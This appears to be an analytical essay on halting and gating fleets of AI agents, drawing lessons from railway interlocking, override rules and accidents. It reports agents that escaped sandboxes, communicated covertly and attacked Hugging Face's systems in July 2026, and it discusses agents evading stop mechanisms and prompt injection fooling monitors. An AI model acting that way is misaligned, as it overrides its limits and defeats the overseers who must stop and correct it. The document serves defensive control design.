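# Override authority for centrally coordinated fleets of AI agents: lessons from railway signalling

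## Fleets, coordinators and two kinds of override

Override authority is the power to countermand an automated system while it is running. For AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks through tools or machines with little human involvement), it consists of the power to halt agents that would otherwise continue and the power to let an agent act after a safety check has refused. Railways have managed both powers for more than a century, and investigators have published their findings on railway accidents for much of that time, so there is a long record of how each power goes wrong. Operators of AI agents have a few years of experience at most.

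The problem is hardest when there are many agents. A fleet is a group of agents that share resources and have one coordinator, which assigns their work and passes commands to them. The coordinator may be a program, an AI model or a staffed control centre. An overseer is a person with authority to intervene in what the fleet does.

### Two fleets

The largest software fleet with a detailed public description is probably one the AI company Anthropic ran in 2026. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how 1,000 agents spent 28.7 hours writing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check step by step. Anthropic told one agent, the coordinator, to split the problem into parts and assign them to the other 999, which claimed tasks and logged finished work in a shared database. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, a sealed-off virtual machine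 with no internet access, and its requests to the database and the shared code repository went through a gateway outside the sandboxes. A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran.

The agents ran on separate machines because of problems in smaller runs. When Anthropic put 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processor time ran out. Sharing distinguishes a fleet from a collection of individual agents, but it also lets agents harm each other even when each is behaving normally.

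Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) gives a target of 8,000 for the end of 2026. Each car drives itself, but the company decides where the cars may go and can change that for all of them.

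Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide in November 2026, after California regulators took its cars off the state's freeways following repeated incidents in construction zones (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The company had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, two in California and three elsewhere (Phoenix, Miami and Austin) (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Stopping everywhere makes sense if the cars run much the same driving software, since a weakness near roadworks in Los Angeles is then likely to exist in Phoenix too. A few days later, Waymo paused rides in the San Francisco Bay Area because of a forecast of Thanksgiving storms (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*).

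### How a railway keeps trains apart

A train can't steer around an obstacle, and at speed it often can't stop within the distance its driver can see, so someone else has to confirm that the track ahead is clear. On early railways, men stood along the line with stopwatches and slowed a train if another had passed too recently. This failed when a train broke down around a bend, because the man with the stopwatch knew when it had passed him but not whether it was still moving.

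The electric telegraph let railways separate trains by distance instead of time. They divided the line into sections called blocks and, in normal working, let only one train into a block at a time. A signal stands at the entrance to each block, and the signaller (in North America, the dispatcher) controls the signals for a stretch of line. Under the original system, the signaller cleared a signal only after learning that the previous train had left the block. Signallers checked that the whole train had left by looking for a marker on the last vehicle, since a missing marker could mean that some wagons were still on the line.

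A green signal gives the driver a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a stated point. If no new authority has arrived by the time the train gets there, it has to stop, so standing still is the default on a railway.

The signaller controls signals through the interlocking, equipment that prevents a green (proceed) signal unless the route is safe. In the worked example in *Why does it fail?* (2026), this means, among other things, that the route is reserved for the train and its points (the movable rails at a junction) are set correctly. The counterpart for AI agents is a permission gate, a check outside the agents that every consequential action must pass.

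On modern lines, machines also do much of the remaining work. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) divides train control into three layers. Automatic train protection enforces speed limits and movement authorities, automatic train operation drives the train within those limits, and automatic train supervision regulates traffic across many trains. In a fleet of AI agents, the coordinator corresponds roughly to supervision and the agent to operation. The permission gate does what protection and the interlocking do together.

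Railways automated safety checks before they automated driving. In the standard grades of automation that the paper sets out, machines secure the route and guard against overspeed at a grade where a human still drives. Machines take over emergency handling only at the last grade, on trains that run with no staff aboard. AI agents have often gained the ability to act before comparable safeguards were in place. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt dangerous systems, notes that many deployed agents can already act on the world but lack sandboxing or a way to reverse their actions.

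### Failing to red

Designers of signalling equipment have to choose what happens when it breaks. The usual way of detecting a train is the track circuit. A current runs through the two rails of a block to a relay, an electrically operated switch, at the far end. While the current flows, it holds the relay in the position that allows a green signal. When a train enters the block, its wheels and axles short-circuit the rails, so the relay drops and the signal turns red.

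The relay also drops if a wire breaks or the battery runs down, so the signal defaults to red and shows green only when every part of the circuit works. Engineers call such equipment fail-safe because a fault leads to the safer condition. A fault of this kind is called a right-side failure, and it leaves a train waiting at a red signal in front of an empty track.

A wrong-side failure leaves the system in an unsafe condition. The standard example is a false green. If a stray wire from another circuit touches the relay's wire, it can hold the relay up while a train is in the block. At Abbots Ripton in England in 1876, a blizzard froze signals in the clear position. Near Clapham Junction in London in 1988, a single stray wire caused a false green, and 35 people died in the collision that followed. Engineers can make such failures much less likely, but not impossible. For example, they can wire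 a relay to need two complete circuits, so that only a pair of stray wires could wrongly hold it up.

Railways wrote the same principle into their staff instructions. Perez found it in the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, in the rules on detonators, small explosive charges that a guard clipped to the rail to warn the next train. A driver who ran over one had to stop, and if no further signal followed, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal. The idea applies to software with little adjustment. When an agent loses contact with its permission gate, stopping is a right-side failure and carrying on is a wrong-side failure.

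### Stopping and releasing

A stop override is a command that halts or restricts agents that would otherwise carry on. Waymo's freeway pause was a stop override that restricted its vehicles. On a railway, the signaller can put a signal back to red. British train crews also carry a device that turns signals red, but none that turns them green. The device is a clip with a short wire, and fixing it across both rails makes the track circuit register a train where there is none, so the signals protecting the block turn red.

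A proceed override is a command that lets an agent take an action that the safety check has blocked. Railways regularly need one because fail-safe equipment turns a signal red whenever a wire breaks, even if the line ahead is clear. Without an override, the line would stay closed until a technician arrived. A train sent to rescue a broken-down one also has to enter an occupied block. In such cases the signaller may authorise the driver to pass a red signal, explaining what lies ahead, and the driver goes slowly enough to stop short of any obstruction.

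Lifting a stop differs from a proceed override. When an overseer lifts a stop, the agents resume work and the permission gate still checks their actions, whereas a proceed override bypasses the gate.

The two commands need different rules because a wrong release is more dangerous than a wrong stop. A wrong stop usually causes a delay. Perez cites the British train operator Greater Anglia, which counted 219 malicious uses of emergency alarms in 2018 and put the total delay at over 4,100 minutes, or about 19 minutes each. That is a nuisance, but trains can make up the lost time. A wrong release removes the last protection, and the train then depends on the driver seeing the obstacle in time.

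Suppose that holding an agent back does harm D through delay, that an accident does harm H, and that going ahead leads to an accident with probability p. The expected harm from going ahead is pH, so holding back is better whenever p is greater than D/H. If an accident is 1,000 times as harmful as a delay, an overseer should stop the agents even when the chance of an accident is only a little over one in 1,000, and most of those stops will turn out to have been unnecessary. By the same threshold, an overseer should release agents only when at least 99.9% sure that going ahead is harmless. An overseer who is only 95% sure is accepting a risk 50 times too high.

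The figure of 1,000 is invented, and the real ratio will vary a lot between tasks. But 95% confidence would be enough only if an accident were less than 20 times as bad as the delay, and that ratio seems far too low for a train or a production database. An overseer who orders a release is also going against the evidence, because the check has already found something wrong.

Stopping is usually safe, but not always. Perez gives the counterexample of a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can cause the gas release that operators wanted to prevent. Some software tasks carry a similar risk. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in worse shape than if it had finished.

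### An invented fleet

At a hypothetical company, 200 agents maintain the servers under one coordinator. They install updates, clear full disks and restart hung programs. Each agent takes 30 actions a minute, so the fleet takes 100 a second. A permission gate checks every action that could do damage, and one engineer is on duty as overseer.

One night the engineer notices that several agents are deleting what look like customer backups. She can use a stop override on the whole fleet. If she thinks for 30 seconds first, the agents will take another 3,000 actions. If she stops them for ten minutes and the files turn out to be expired copies, she will have delayed 60,000 actions, nearly all of them routine work that the agents can do later.

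The same night, the gate has no record of a completed backup, so it blocks an agent from wiping a disk. The engineer is fairly sure that the backup finished and that the record is out of date. A proceed override would clear the blockage at once and affect only one of the 6,000 actions in that minute, but the data would be lost if she's wrong.

### Where the comparison is weak

Railways are a better guide to some fleets than to others. Anthropic's 1,000 agents looked a good deal like trains because they had sealed sandboxes, known connections and a check before each command. Agents with broad internet access look much less like trains.

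An operator, or another agent with the right access, can copy an AI agent in moments, which is impossible with a train. A stop command therefore has to cover agents that didn't exist when the overseer gave it. Copies also tend to share their flaws, whereas a cracked wheel on one train is only weak evidence that other trains have the same fault.

Perez points out that a halted AI system leaves behind tasks it has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent. In the server example, if an agent had scheduled a clean-up script for three in the morning, stopping the agent at two would not stop the script.

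Agents may also resist being stopped. A train resists only through its momentum, as Perez puts it, but a capable enough agent can model the mechanism meant to stop it and find a way around it.

Agents' activity is also harder to locate than a train. A track circuit shows the signaller which block a halted train is in. An agent's task can be spread over several companies' computers, and Perez argues that the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of it, but none of them can stop all of it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out onto the internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI took four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents.

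If every train on a railway will stop when told to, the whole railway can be stopped. The same may not be true of a fleet of agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that a group does not necessarily have the properties of its members, and gives corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction, as an example. Testing agents one at a time, as a railway would test brakes, could therefore miss the failure that matters most in a fleet.

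## The check that every action must pass

On a railway, the interlocking performs this check. It compares the signaller's request with the routes already in force and the state of the track, then either allows a green signal or holds the signal at red. The train's purpose and the driver's skill do not affect the result.

### Setting a route

Suppose a signaller requests a route from the signal outside a station to platform 3. Pachl (2021), in *Railway Signalling Principles*, gives five conditions for a safe route. The points along it must be in the right position and locked. They must stay locked for as long as the train has authority to run over them. The interlocking must exclude conflicting movements. The route must be protected against anything running into it from a side track, which engineers call flank protection. Every section the train may enter must be clear.

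The interlocking first checks whether another train already has a route that crosses the requested one. If so, it rejects the request. Otherwise it moves the points and locks them so that they can't shift under a moving train. It then uses the track circuits to check that the line is clear before it allows the signal to turn green. Once the train has passed the signal, the signal returns to red, and the route stays locked until the train has cleared it. Many interlockings release the route section by section, so that other trains can use the first points while this train is still crossing the last.

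Locking the points for one route prevents many conflicts, because it rules out any route that needs those points in the opposite position. Designers have to explicitly list the conflicts this doesn't prevent, such as when two trains approach the same platform track from opposite ends, or when two lines cross without movable points.

### Approach locking

A signaller may also put a green signal back to red. If a train is already close, it may not be able to stop in time, and moving the points at once could derail it or send it into another train's path. Approach locking prevents this. The signal turns red immediately, but the route beyond it stays locked until the train has had time to stop.

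The US federal definition of approach locking, reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 49.236.760 Locking, approach* (2025), requires a "predetermined time interval". In New South Wales the interval was 120 seconds, according to Greaves's design proposal for the state's railways, *Quick Release of Approach Locking* (2005). On many railways the route releases at once if no train is near. Pachl notes that railways following German principles instead lock the route fully as soon as the signal clears, wherever the train is.

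Greaves wanted a way to release the route sooner, because two minutes is a long time at a busy junction. Proof that the train has passed the signal would be enough, but an "occupied" reading alone doesn't prove this, because a broken track circuit gives the same reading. He compared three designs that use the first two track circuits beyond the signal. The one he took forward releases the route only after the first section becomes occupied, then both, then only the second. A blown fuse can't produce that sequence, but an intermittent fault affecting both sections could.

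### From routes to leases

A permission gate for agents can follow the same steps. Where a railway shows a green signal, the gate grants a lease, a permission that expires at a set time unless the gate renews it.

| Interlocking | Permission gate |
|---|---|
| The signaller requests a route | An agent requests permission, naming the action, the resources and the time it needs |
| The interlocking excludes conflicting routes | The gate compares the request with the leases in force, using a conflict table |
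| The points move and lock | The gate locks the resources |
| Track circuits prove the line clear | The gate reads the current state from the resources themselves |
| The signal turns green | The gate issues a lease |
| The train clears the route, which releases | The gate confirms that the work is finished and unlocks the resources |

The conflict table must also cover conflicts between agents that use different resources. Suppose one agent is about to restart a database server and another is about to restart its standby. Either restart is harmless on its own, but together they take the database offline. This conflict needs its own entry, as does the one between two trains approaching the same platform.

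The database should accept commands only through the gate, which is the counterpart of flank protection. Otherwise, an old script could write to the database directly and bypass the lock in the gate.

### Two agents and one database

The grant rule for a request q can be written as one condition, where ∧ means "and":

grant(q) = permitted(q) ∧ no_conflict(q) ∧ locked(q) ∧ proved(q)

The first term is true if the rules allow this agent to take this kind of action. The second is true if no lease in force conflicts with the request. The third is true once the gate has locked every resource involved, and the fourth is true if a fresh reading shows that the resources are in the required state. If the gate can't determine whether a term is true, for example because it has lost its record of leases, the term counts as false.

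Suppose agent 17 in the 200-agent fleet is installing an update that adds a column to the customer database, while agent 142 is deleting old rows from the same database to free disk space. The gate allows such changes only if there is a recent backup, no other operation is in progress, and the database layout matches the version named in the request.

At 02:00:00, agent 17 requests five minutes of access and names layout version 41. All four terms are true, so agent 17 gets a lease until 02:05:00. A second later, agent 142 requests access. Any two writes to the same database are listed in the table as a conflict, so the second term is false and the gate denies the request.

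Agent 17 reports that it has finished at 02:03:20. The gate queries the database, finds nothing still running and unlocks it. Agent 142 tries again, but its request still names version 41 and the layout is now version 42, so this time the fourth term is false. The agent has to read the new layout and check that its deletion still makes sense before it tries a third time.

The gate must lock the database before reading the state, or another agent could change the state between the two steps. Checking for conflicts and taking the lock must also be a single indivisible step. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together when no lease is in force could both pass the check and succeed.

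Approach locking matters if the engineer on duty revokes agent 17's lease at 02:02. The gate can refuse new commands at once, but commands the agent has already sent may still be running. The lock should therefore stay on until the database confirms that no commands are outstanding. A timer can replace that confirmation only if late commands have no effect. One way to ensure this is to number the leases and have the database reject any command with an old lease number.

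### Keeping the gate simple and outside the models

A language model could do the checking instead, and many operators use one. In Anthropic's 1,000-agent fleet, a classifier checked each command. Unlike a fixed rule, a model can judge what a command is for. But text that misleads an agent, such as an instruction planted in a web page, may also mislead the model monitoring that agent, whereas it can't change the result of a rule that compares lease numbers.

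A deterministic gate always gives the same answer to the same request in the same state, so engineers can test it, reproduce a wrong decision and fix the cause. Simplicity matters because protective equipment can itself fail. Greaves writes that in approach locking, looser checks of the train's sequence let more faults through, but a more complex arrangement has more ways to fail and can create new hazards.

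I think it is best to use both the gate and the model, with the model able to add refusals but never to overturn the gate's. The model's verdict then becomes a fifth term in the formula, joined by "and". Using both blocks more work, because each check has its own false alarms.

### What gates have achieved so far

Researchers call this kind of checking run-time enforcement. One of the most thorough tests is *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a gate built at Google DeepMind for agents that work through a command line. The text of a command often doesn't reveal what it will do, since a short script can send a file across the internet. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, records its requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic. It makes the changes permanent if the rules allow everything the command did, and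 otherwise discards them.

Tether also tracks where data goes. In the paper's example, an agent may upload a status report but not the company's inventory. If the agent copies the inventory into the report, the report inherits the label "sensitive", and Tether blocks the same upload command it allowed before. The team wrote the 24 rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved seven properties of them. One is that secret data never leaves the local network, however many steps an agent takes.

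The team then replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks. Some runs contained only ordinary work, and others also contained a hidden attack. For comparison, the team tested Auto Mode, the model-based monitor in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, both with its default settings and with Tether's rules given to it as text.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Legitimate runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
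| Auto Mode, default | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's rules | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Auto Mode sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run. When given the rules, it blocked less of the legitimate work than Tether did but missed more attacks.

Tether's perfect score covers only attacks whose actions it can trace. About 28% of runs on one benchmark and 22% on the other require judging content, such as whether code in a permitted file is malicious. Another 36% and 72%, respectively, involve background processes or databases, which Tether can detect but not follow in detail, so it has to block them or ask a person. The database example above would fall into this group. The team also refined Tether's rules using benchmark runs, so Tether could well block a larger share of legitimate work on unfamiliar tasks.

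Of the 74 legitimate runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved edits to protected files that the task hadn't requested, and seven contacted undeclared websites or servers. Sistla and colleagues consider those 57 refusals correct. The other 17 involved commands such as a search through every file, which also opens secret files. On that view, about 1% of legitimate runs were clearly blocked by mistake.

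Even so, if a fleet had 200 agents that each did 50 jobs a day, blocking 4.7% of legitimate jobs would mean about 470 wrong refusals daily. If one job in 10,000 were an attack, nearly every refusal would be a false alarm, and each would be a candidate for a proceed override.

However, a refusal doesn't always reduce the work that agents complete. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that a deterministic gate raised task success on one benchmark because it stopped agents from silently corrupting data they needed later. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that checks a plan in advance, so that an agent has an alternative when the monitor blocks a step.

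Fleets need rules that span several agents. One agent might read a secret file and pass the contents to a second, which uploads them, without either agent's history looking suspicious on its own. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), can base a decision on such links between agents. *ProbGuard* (2025) instead predicts violations from a probabilistic model of an agent's behaviour. These predictions could give an overseer early warning, but they are a poor substitute for a check that blocks forbidden actions.

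### Why a language model has no safety rating

Railway engineers set a tolerable hazard rate, for example for false green signals, and divide it among the functions that could cause the hazard. The European standard EN 50129 (NEN, 2018) then assigns each function a Safety Integrity Level from 1 to 4. At Level 4, the strictest, the tolerable rate of dangerous failure is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour. A single unit would average at least 11,000 years between such failures. BSI's *BS EN 50129* (2026) replaced the 2018 edition in May 2026.

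Engineers get near such figures by combining less reliable parts. In one of the standard's examples, two identical units each fail once in 10,000 hours, and the system detects a failure and makes it safe within an hour. The rate at which both fail together is about 2 × (10⁻⁴)² × 1, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. This calculation holds only if the units fail independently, and a shared design fault can make both fail at once.

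The standard treats such systematic failures, which include software errors, as infeasible to quantify and prescribes development methods for them instead. Even for railways, it is uncertain whether equipment developed this way meets the target in service. Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, counted about 710 million hours of Level 4 equipment in use without an accident. Because most dangerous failures don't cause accidents, the best failure rate he could support was 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is worse than Level 4 requires. He suspected that fuller data would lower the estimate to about 10⁻⁸.

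Engineers have no starting point for calculating a language model's rate of failure per hour. Its mistakes come mostly from training rather than worn-out parts, and a second copy makes the same ones. They also depend on the input, which an attacker can choose. Engineers can't easily estimate the rate from experience in service, because 10,000 copies would take more than a year to accumulate 10⁸ hours, and many operators would have replaced the model by then. Developers can measure how many attacks a model misses on a benchmark, but that doesn't give a failure rate per hour.

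Tether has no such rating either. Its proofs cover the rules but not the software that traces what commands do. When the team set an AI agent to attack an early version, 40% of the attacks succeeded, partly because the tracing missed hard links, which give one file a second name. The rate fell to zero over three versions as the team fixed the gaps.

### Clapham Junction

The Clapham Junction collision of 1988 shows how faulty wiring can defeat a sound design. *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989), the report of the official inquiry, traced the fault to Sunday 27 November, when a technician was bringing a new signal into use. The signal was meant to check two successive track circuits, DL and DM, but an old wire bypassed the relay for DL. The technician should have disconnected this wire at both ends. He left one end attached to a fuse and pushed the other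 aside, bare and uncut, close to its old terminal.

Two weeks later he replaced the relay next to it. The work disturbed the old wire, which moved back into contact with the terminal. With ∨ meaning "or", the intended condition for a green or yellow signal was:

DM clear ∧ DL clear

The wire changed it to:

DM clear ∧ (DL clear ∨ old wire touching)

While the wire was touching, the part in brackets was always true, so a train standing on DL had no effect on the signal.

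The next morning, 28 trains passed safely because they were far enough apart. Several drivers saw signals change in an odd order but assumed that the signaller had a reason. Then a driver stopped at the following signal to telephone the signaller, trusting that the signal behind him was red. It was still showing proceed, and the next train ran into the back of his.

Hidden concluded that an independent wire count would have prevented the accident. In a wire count, someone other than the installer compares the wires present with the diagram. British Rail's instructions required one, but neither the supervisor, who was working outside on the track all day, nor the testing engineer did it. The technician said nobody had ever counted the wires after he had worked on them.

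In 2009, engineers installed a point machine containing extra wiring at Greenhill Upper Junction in Scotland, and the tester again skipped the wire count. In 2017, a collision occurred during signalling work at Waterloo. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch noted similarities to Clapham in *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018) and feared that the industry was forgetting what it had learned. The investigators' slides, also titled *Collision at London Waterloo*, describe a test desk connected to the working railway by 664 wires. The sheets that the engineers used to check the installation did not show this wiring.

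### Changing the rules on a live gate

A forgotten exception in a permission gate is the equivalent of the old wire. Suppose the server company adds a rule that agents may change a database only if it has a recent backup, but an old exemption for maintenance agents remains. The gate then allows a change if the database has a recent backup or the agent does maintenance. Every agent in this fleet does maintenance, so the new rule has no effect.

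Testing with legitimate requests won't reveal this, because the gate grants them with or without the exemption. Engineers need to send requests that the gate ought to refuse, such as one for a database with no backup. *ToolGuardian* (2026) also notes that deterministic rules can be incorrect, and recommends mutation tests, in which engineers deliberately break a rule to see whether any test fails.

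A wire count for software would list every rule and exemption the gate is running. Someone who didn't write the change would compare the list with the approved design and hold back the release if the list contained anything the design didn't. Proofs help too. Sistla and colleagues proved that other rules can't bypass a policy marked as required, although a forgotten exemption inside that policy could still weaken it.

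Railway engineers took the line out of use while they connected the new signal. The equivalent for a fleet is to stop issuing leases, wait for the existing ones to end and their locks to release, and only then switch the rules. With five-minute leases, that could delay up to 30,000 of the fleet's actions. If the company can't accept the delay, the gate can grant only actions that both the old and the new rules allow until the last old lease has ended. It should never grant an action that only one set allows, because that would recreate the fault at Clapham.

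Testing should also continue after the new rules take effect. The second job at Clapham didn't call for a testing engineer because it was a like-for-like replacement, yet it made a harmless leftover wire deadly. American rules require railroads to test approach locking after any modification or disturbance, and at least every two years. A software gate can be tested far more often. The company could send it a forbidden request every minute, aimed at a dummy database, and suspend all new leases if the gate ever grants the request.

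## Stopping every agent in a fleet

A permission gate blocks one action at a time. If many agents are doing harm that its rules don't cover, or if the gate is faulty, an overseer has to stop the whole fleet. That takes five stages: a person or a monitor detects the problem, someone decides to stop the agents, the command reaches them, they halt, and the overseer gets confirmation that they have.

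### What ninety seconds costs

At 100 actions a second, the 200 agents in the hypothetical server fleet take 9,000 actions before they halt if a stop takes 90 seconds. The time might divide like this:

| Stage | Time | Actions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 40 seconds | 4,000 |
| Decision | 30 seconds | 3,000 |
| Transmission | 5 seconds | 500 |
| Execution | 15 seconds | 1,500 |

With these invented times, doubling the network's speed would prevent only 250 actions. Letting a monitor stop the fleet without waiting for the engineer would prevent 3,000, but it would also cause some unnecessary stops.

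Most of the 9,000 actions may be harmless. If only four agents are deleting backups, those four take 180 actions in 90 seconds. The engineer could stop just those four, but she would first have to identify them, which may well take longer than stopping the whole fleet.

Confirmation matters more as a fleet grows. If each agent has a 99% chance of receiving and obeying the stop command, and failures are independent, the chance that all 200 stop is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. At 99.9% per agent, it is about 82%. The overseer therefore needs to compare the number of halted agents with a list of those that were running. The list should come from the machines that run the agents, because the coordinator's list may leave out copies. An agent's message that it has stopped is weak evidence. A gate log with no new requests is better evidence, as long as the agents cannot bypass the gate.

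### Detonators, radio calls and stop messages

Railways originally relied on whoever was nearest the danger. Perez found that the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules required drivers, guards, gatekeepers and fog-signalmen to carry detonators on duty. Any of them who saw an obstruction could stop the next train without first finding and persuading a signaller.

If a train stalled, the rear guard walked back along the line. He laid one detonator after a quarter of a mile, another after half a mile, and three more, ten yards apart, at three-quarters of a mile or beyond. The walk took about 15 minutes. The rule that silence meant danger helped if the guard was still walking or had been hurt. The 1933 rule book kept the same distances, but faster trains needed more room to stop, and the walk eventually became too long to be practical.

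Giving everyone the power to stop a machine doesn't ensure that anyone will stop it. In February 2026, a man's clothing caught in an escalator at Davis station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Perez reports that the transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the button. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

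Radio has cut the transmission time from minutes to seconds. On many European lines, a driver or signaller can press a button to send an emergency call to every train in the area. Drivers who receive it must stop or slow down, depending on the country's rules. The call has to reach the right people, and the dispatcher's call before the 2016 collision at Bad Aibling in Germany did not.

The European Train Control System, which sends movement authorities to trains by radio, can stop a train without waiting for the driver. A train that receives an unconditional stop message brakes at once. A conditional message gives a point at which the train should stop, and the on-board computer rejects the message if the train has already passed that point. In both cases the computer sends a reply that identifies the message and reports how it was handled. The control centre can then tell which trains have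 accepted the command and which have rejected it or never received it.

Railways can also limit how long a train may go without a valid radio message before it brakes by itself. This automates the detonator rule, and it works even if the fault that made a stop necessary has also cut the radio link.

### Holland Park

A stop can work perfectly and still leave people in danger if nobody responds to it. *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (Rail Accident Investigation Branch, 2014) reconstructs such a case almost second by second.

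On 25 August 2013, a crowded Central line train arrived at Holland Park with smoke coming from a faulty motor. Staff at the previous station had reported a burning smell, and the control room had telephoned Holland Park to ask for someone to investigate, but RAIB found no evidence that anyone did. The train moved off. After about five metres, a passenger pulled an alarm handle and the emergency brake came on. (Had the whole train been in the tunnel, it would have carried on to the next station, where staff can deal with an emergency more easily.)

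The front of the train was now in the tunnel, and all the doors were locked. The driver spoke to one carriage over the intercom. Passengers there reportedly shouted that there was a fire, but he thought they said "fight". He called the line controller 47 seconds after the train stopped, then left his cab to look. Nobody made an announcement to the rest of the train, where passengers were pulling more alarms, seven in all.

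About 100 seconds after the train stopped, the first passenger climbed out between two carriages, over a safety barrier and onto the platform. Around a dozen others followed, including children. A member of staff opened one set of doors after about three minutes, and the driver opened the rest just under four minutes after the stop. The train was not on fire, and RAIB had no reports of injuries.

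RAIB attributes the escape at Holland Park partly to the lack of any visible response to the alarms. The smoke alone doesn't explain the panic, because passengers reportedly stayed calm three months later when a train at South Kensington station produced heavier smoke. The driver at Holland Park was experienced, but the five alarms he had dealt with since 2009 had each involved a single handle. He also didn't know about the burning smell, because the controller he spoke to didn't mention it.

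London Underground used the incident in staff training for some years but later dropped it, according to RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024). In May 2023, passengers at Clapham Common also waited for information and then let themselves out of the train. According to Perez, about 100 of an estimated 500 people on board did so.

An engineer who presses a stop button and sees nothing happen may try something more drastic, such as cutting the power to machines that were already shutting down safely. The control screen should show at once that the command has arrived, then show how many agents have halted as the count rises. It should also group alerts that share a cause, so that if seven monitors react to one fault, the engineer sees one problem with seven warnings, along with any earlier report that might explain it.

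### Where a stop can act

A stop command doesn't have to go to the agents themselves. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes stops at levels ranging from the physical infrastructure that runs an AI system to the software through which it acts. Each level has at least one "intervention owner", a party with technical control of the switch there. The owner may not be the company that built the AI system.

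Applied to a fleet, the scheme gives roughly five levels:

| Level | Who controls it | Narrow stop | Broad stop | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The company running the agents | End one agent's program | End every agent and the coordinator | Commands already sent; copies elsewhere |
| Tools | Whoever runs the gate or the tool | Withdraw one tool from one agent | Refuse every new lease | Any action that bypasses the gate |
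| Credentials | The service that issued them | Revoke one agent's key | Revoke a key that the whole fleet shares | Work under other keys |
| Network | The company, its cloud provider or an internet provider | Block one address | Disconnect a data centre | Work inside the disconnected part |
| Chips and power | The data centre's operator | Switch off one chip | Switch off the building | Copies in other data centres |

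A broader stop needs less knowledge of what has gone wrong, but it halts more unrelated work. Switching off a data centre would stop the server company's 200 agents along with every other customer's programs. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest looking for the least disruptive measure that will end the incident, which means finding out where it started, who owns the right switch and how to reach them. They add that someone must verify that the measure worked. If a person is misusing a commercial model, blocking their access may be enough, but stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may take a combination of broader measures by several organisations.

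For the server fleet, the engineer could first use a single command to make the gate stop granting leases and revoke existing ones. If some actions continue, she could revoke the agents' credentials, and if that doesn't stop them all, end the agents' programs. She should arrange these steps in advance and keep the cloud provider's emergency number at hand, because the fleet takes 6,000 actions a minute and could keep acting while she looked it up.

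Hall (2026), in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, asked specialists how hard such stops would be. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, thinks a local cut-off is probably trivial to build, because someone can unplug a cable, but that a worldwide stop would be almost impossible. He also doubts that companies would use a switch if they had one, since shutting down costs them money and lets competitors get ahead.

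Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests building a keep-alive signal into data-centre chips. Each chip would run only if an authorised message arrived every minute. As with a lease, the chips would stop if the messages ended, and the server fleet could take at most 6,000 more actions before then. The drawback is that a broken cable, or anyone able to interrupt the signal, could stop every chip that depends on it.

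### The July 2026 incident

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face could see the harm, but OpenAI controlled the agents. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. According to Perez's summary of their count, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating with one another, and 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so these figures leave out anything the agents did outside that week.

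The companies' own accounts give these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | After an alert, OpenAI's on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
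| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report that every workload using this family of models has shut down |
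| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

Hugging Face stopped the agents on its own systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and staff then removed the intruders' access, replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. The company's own AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what had happened.

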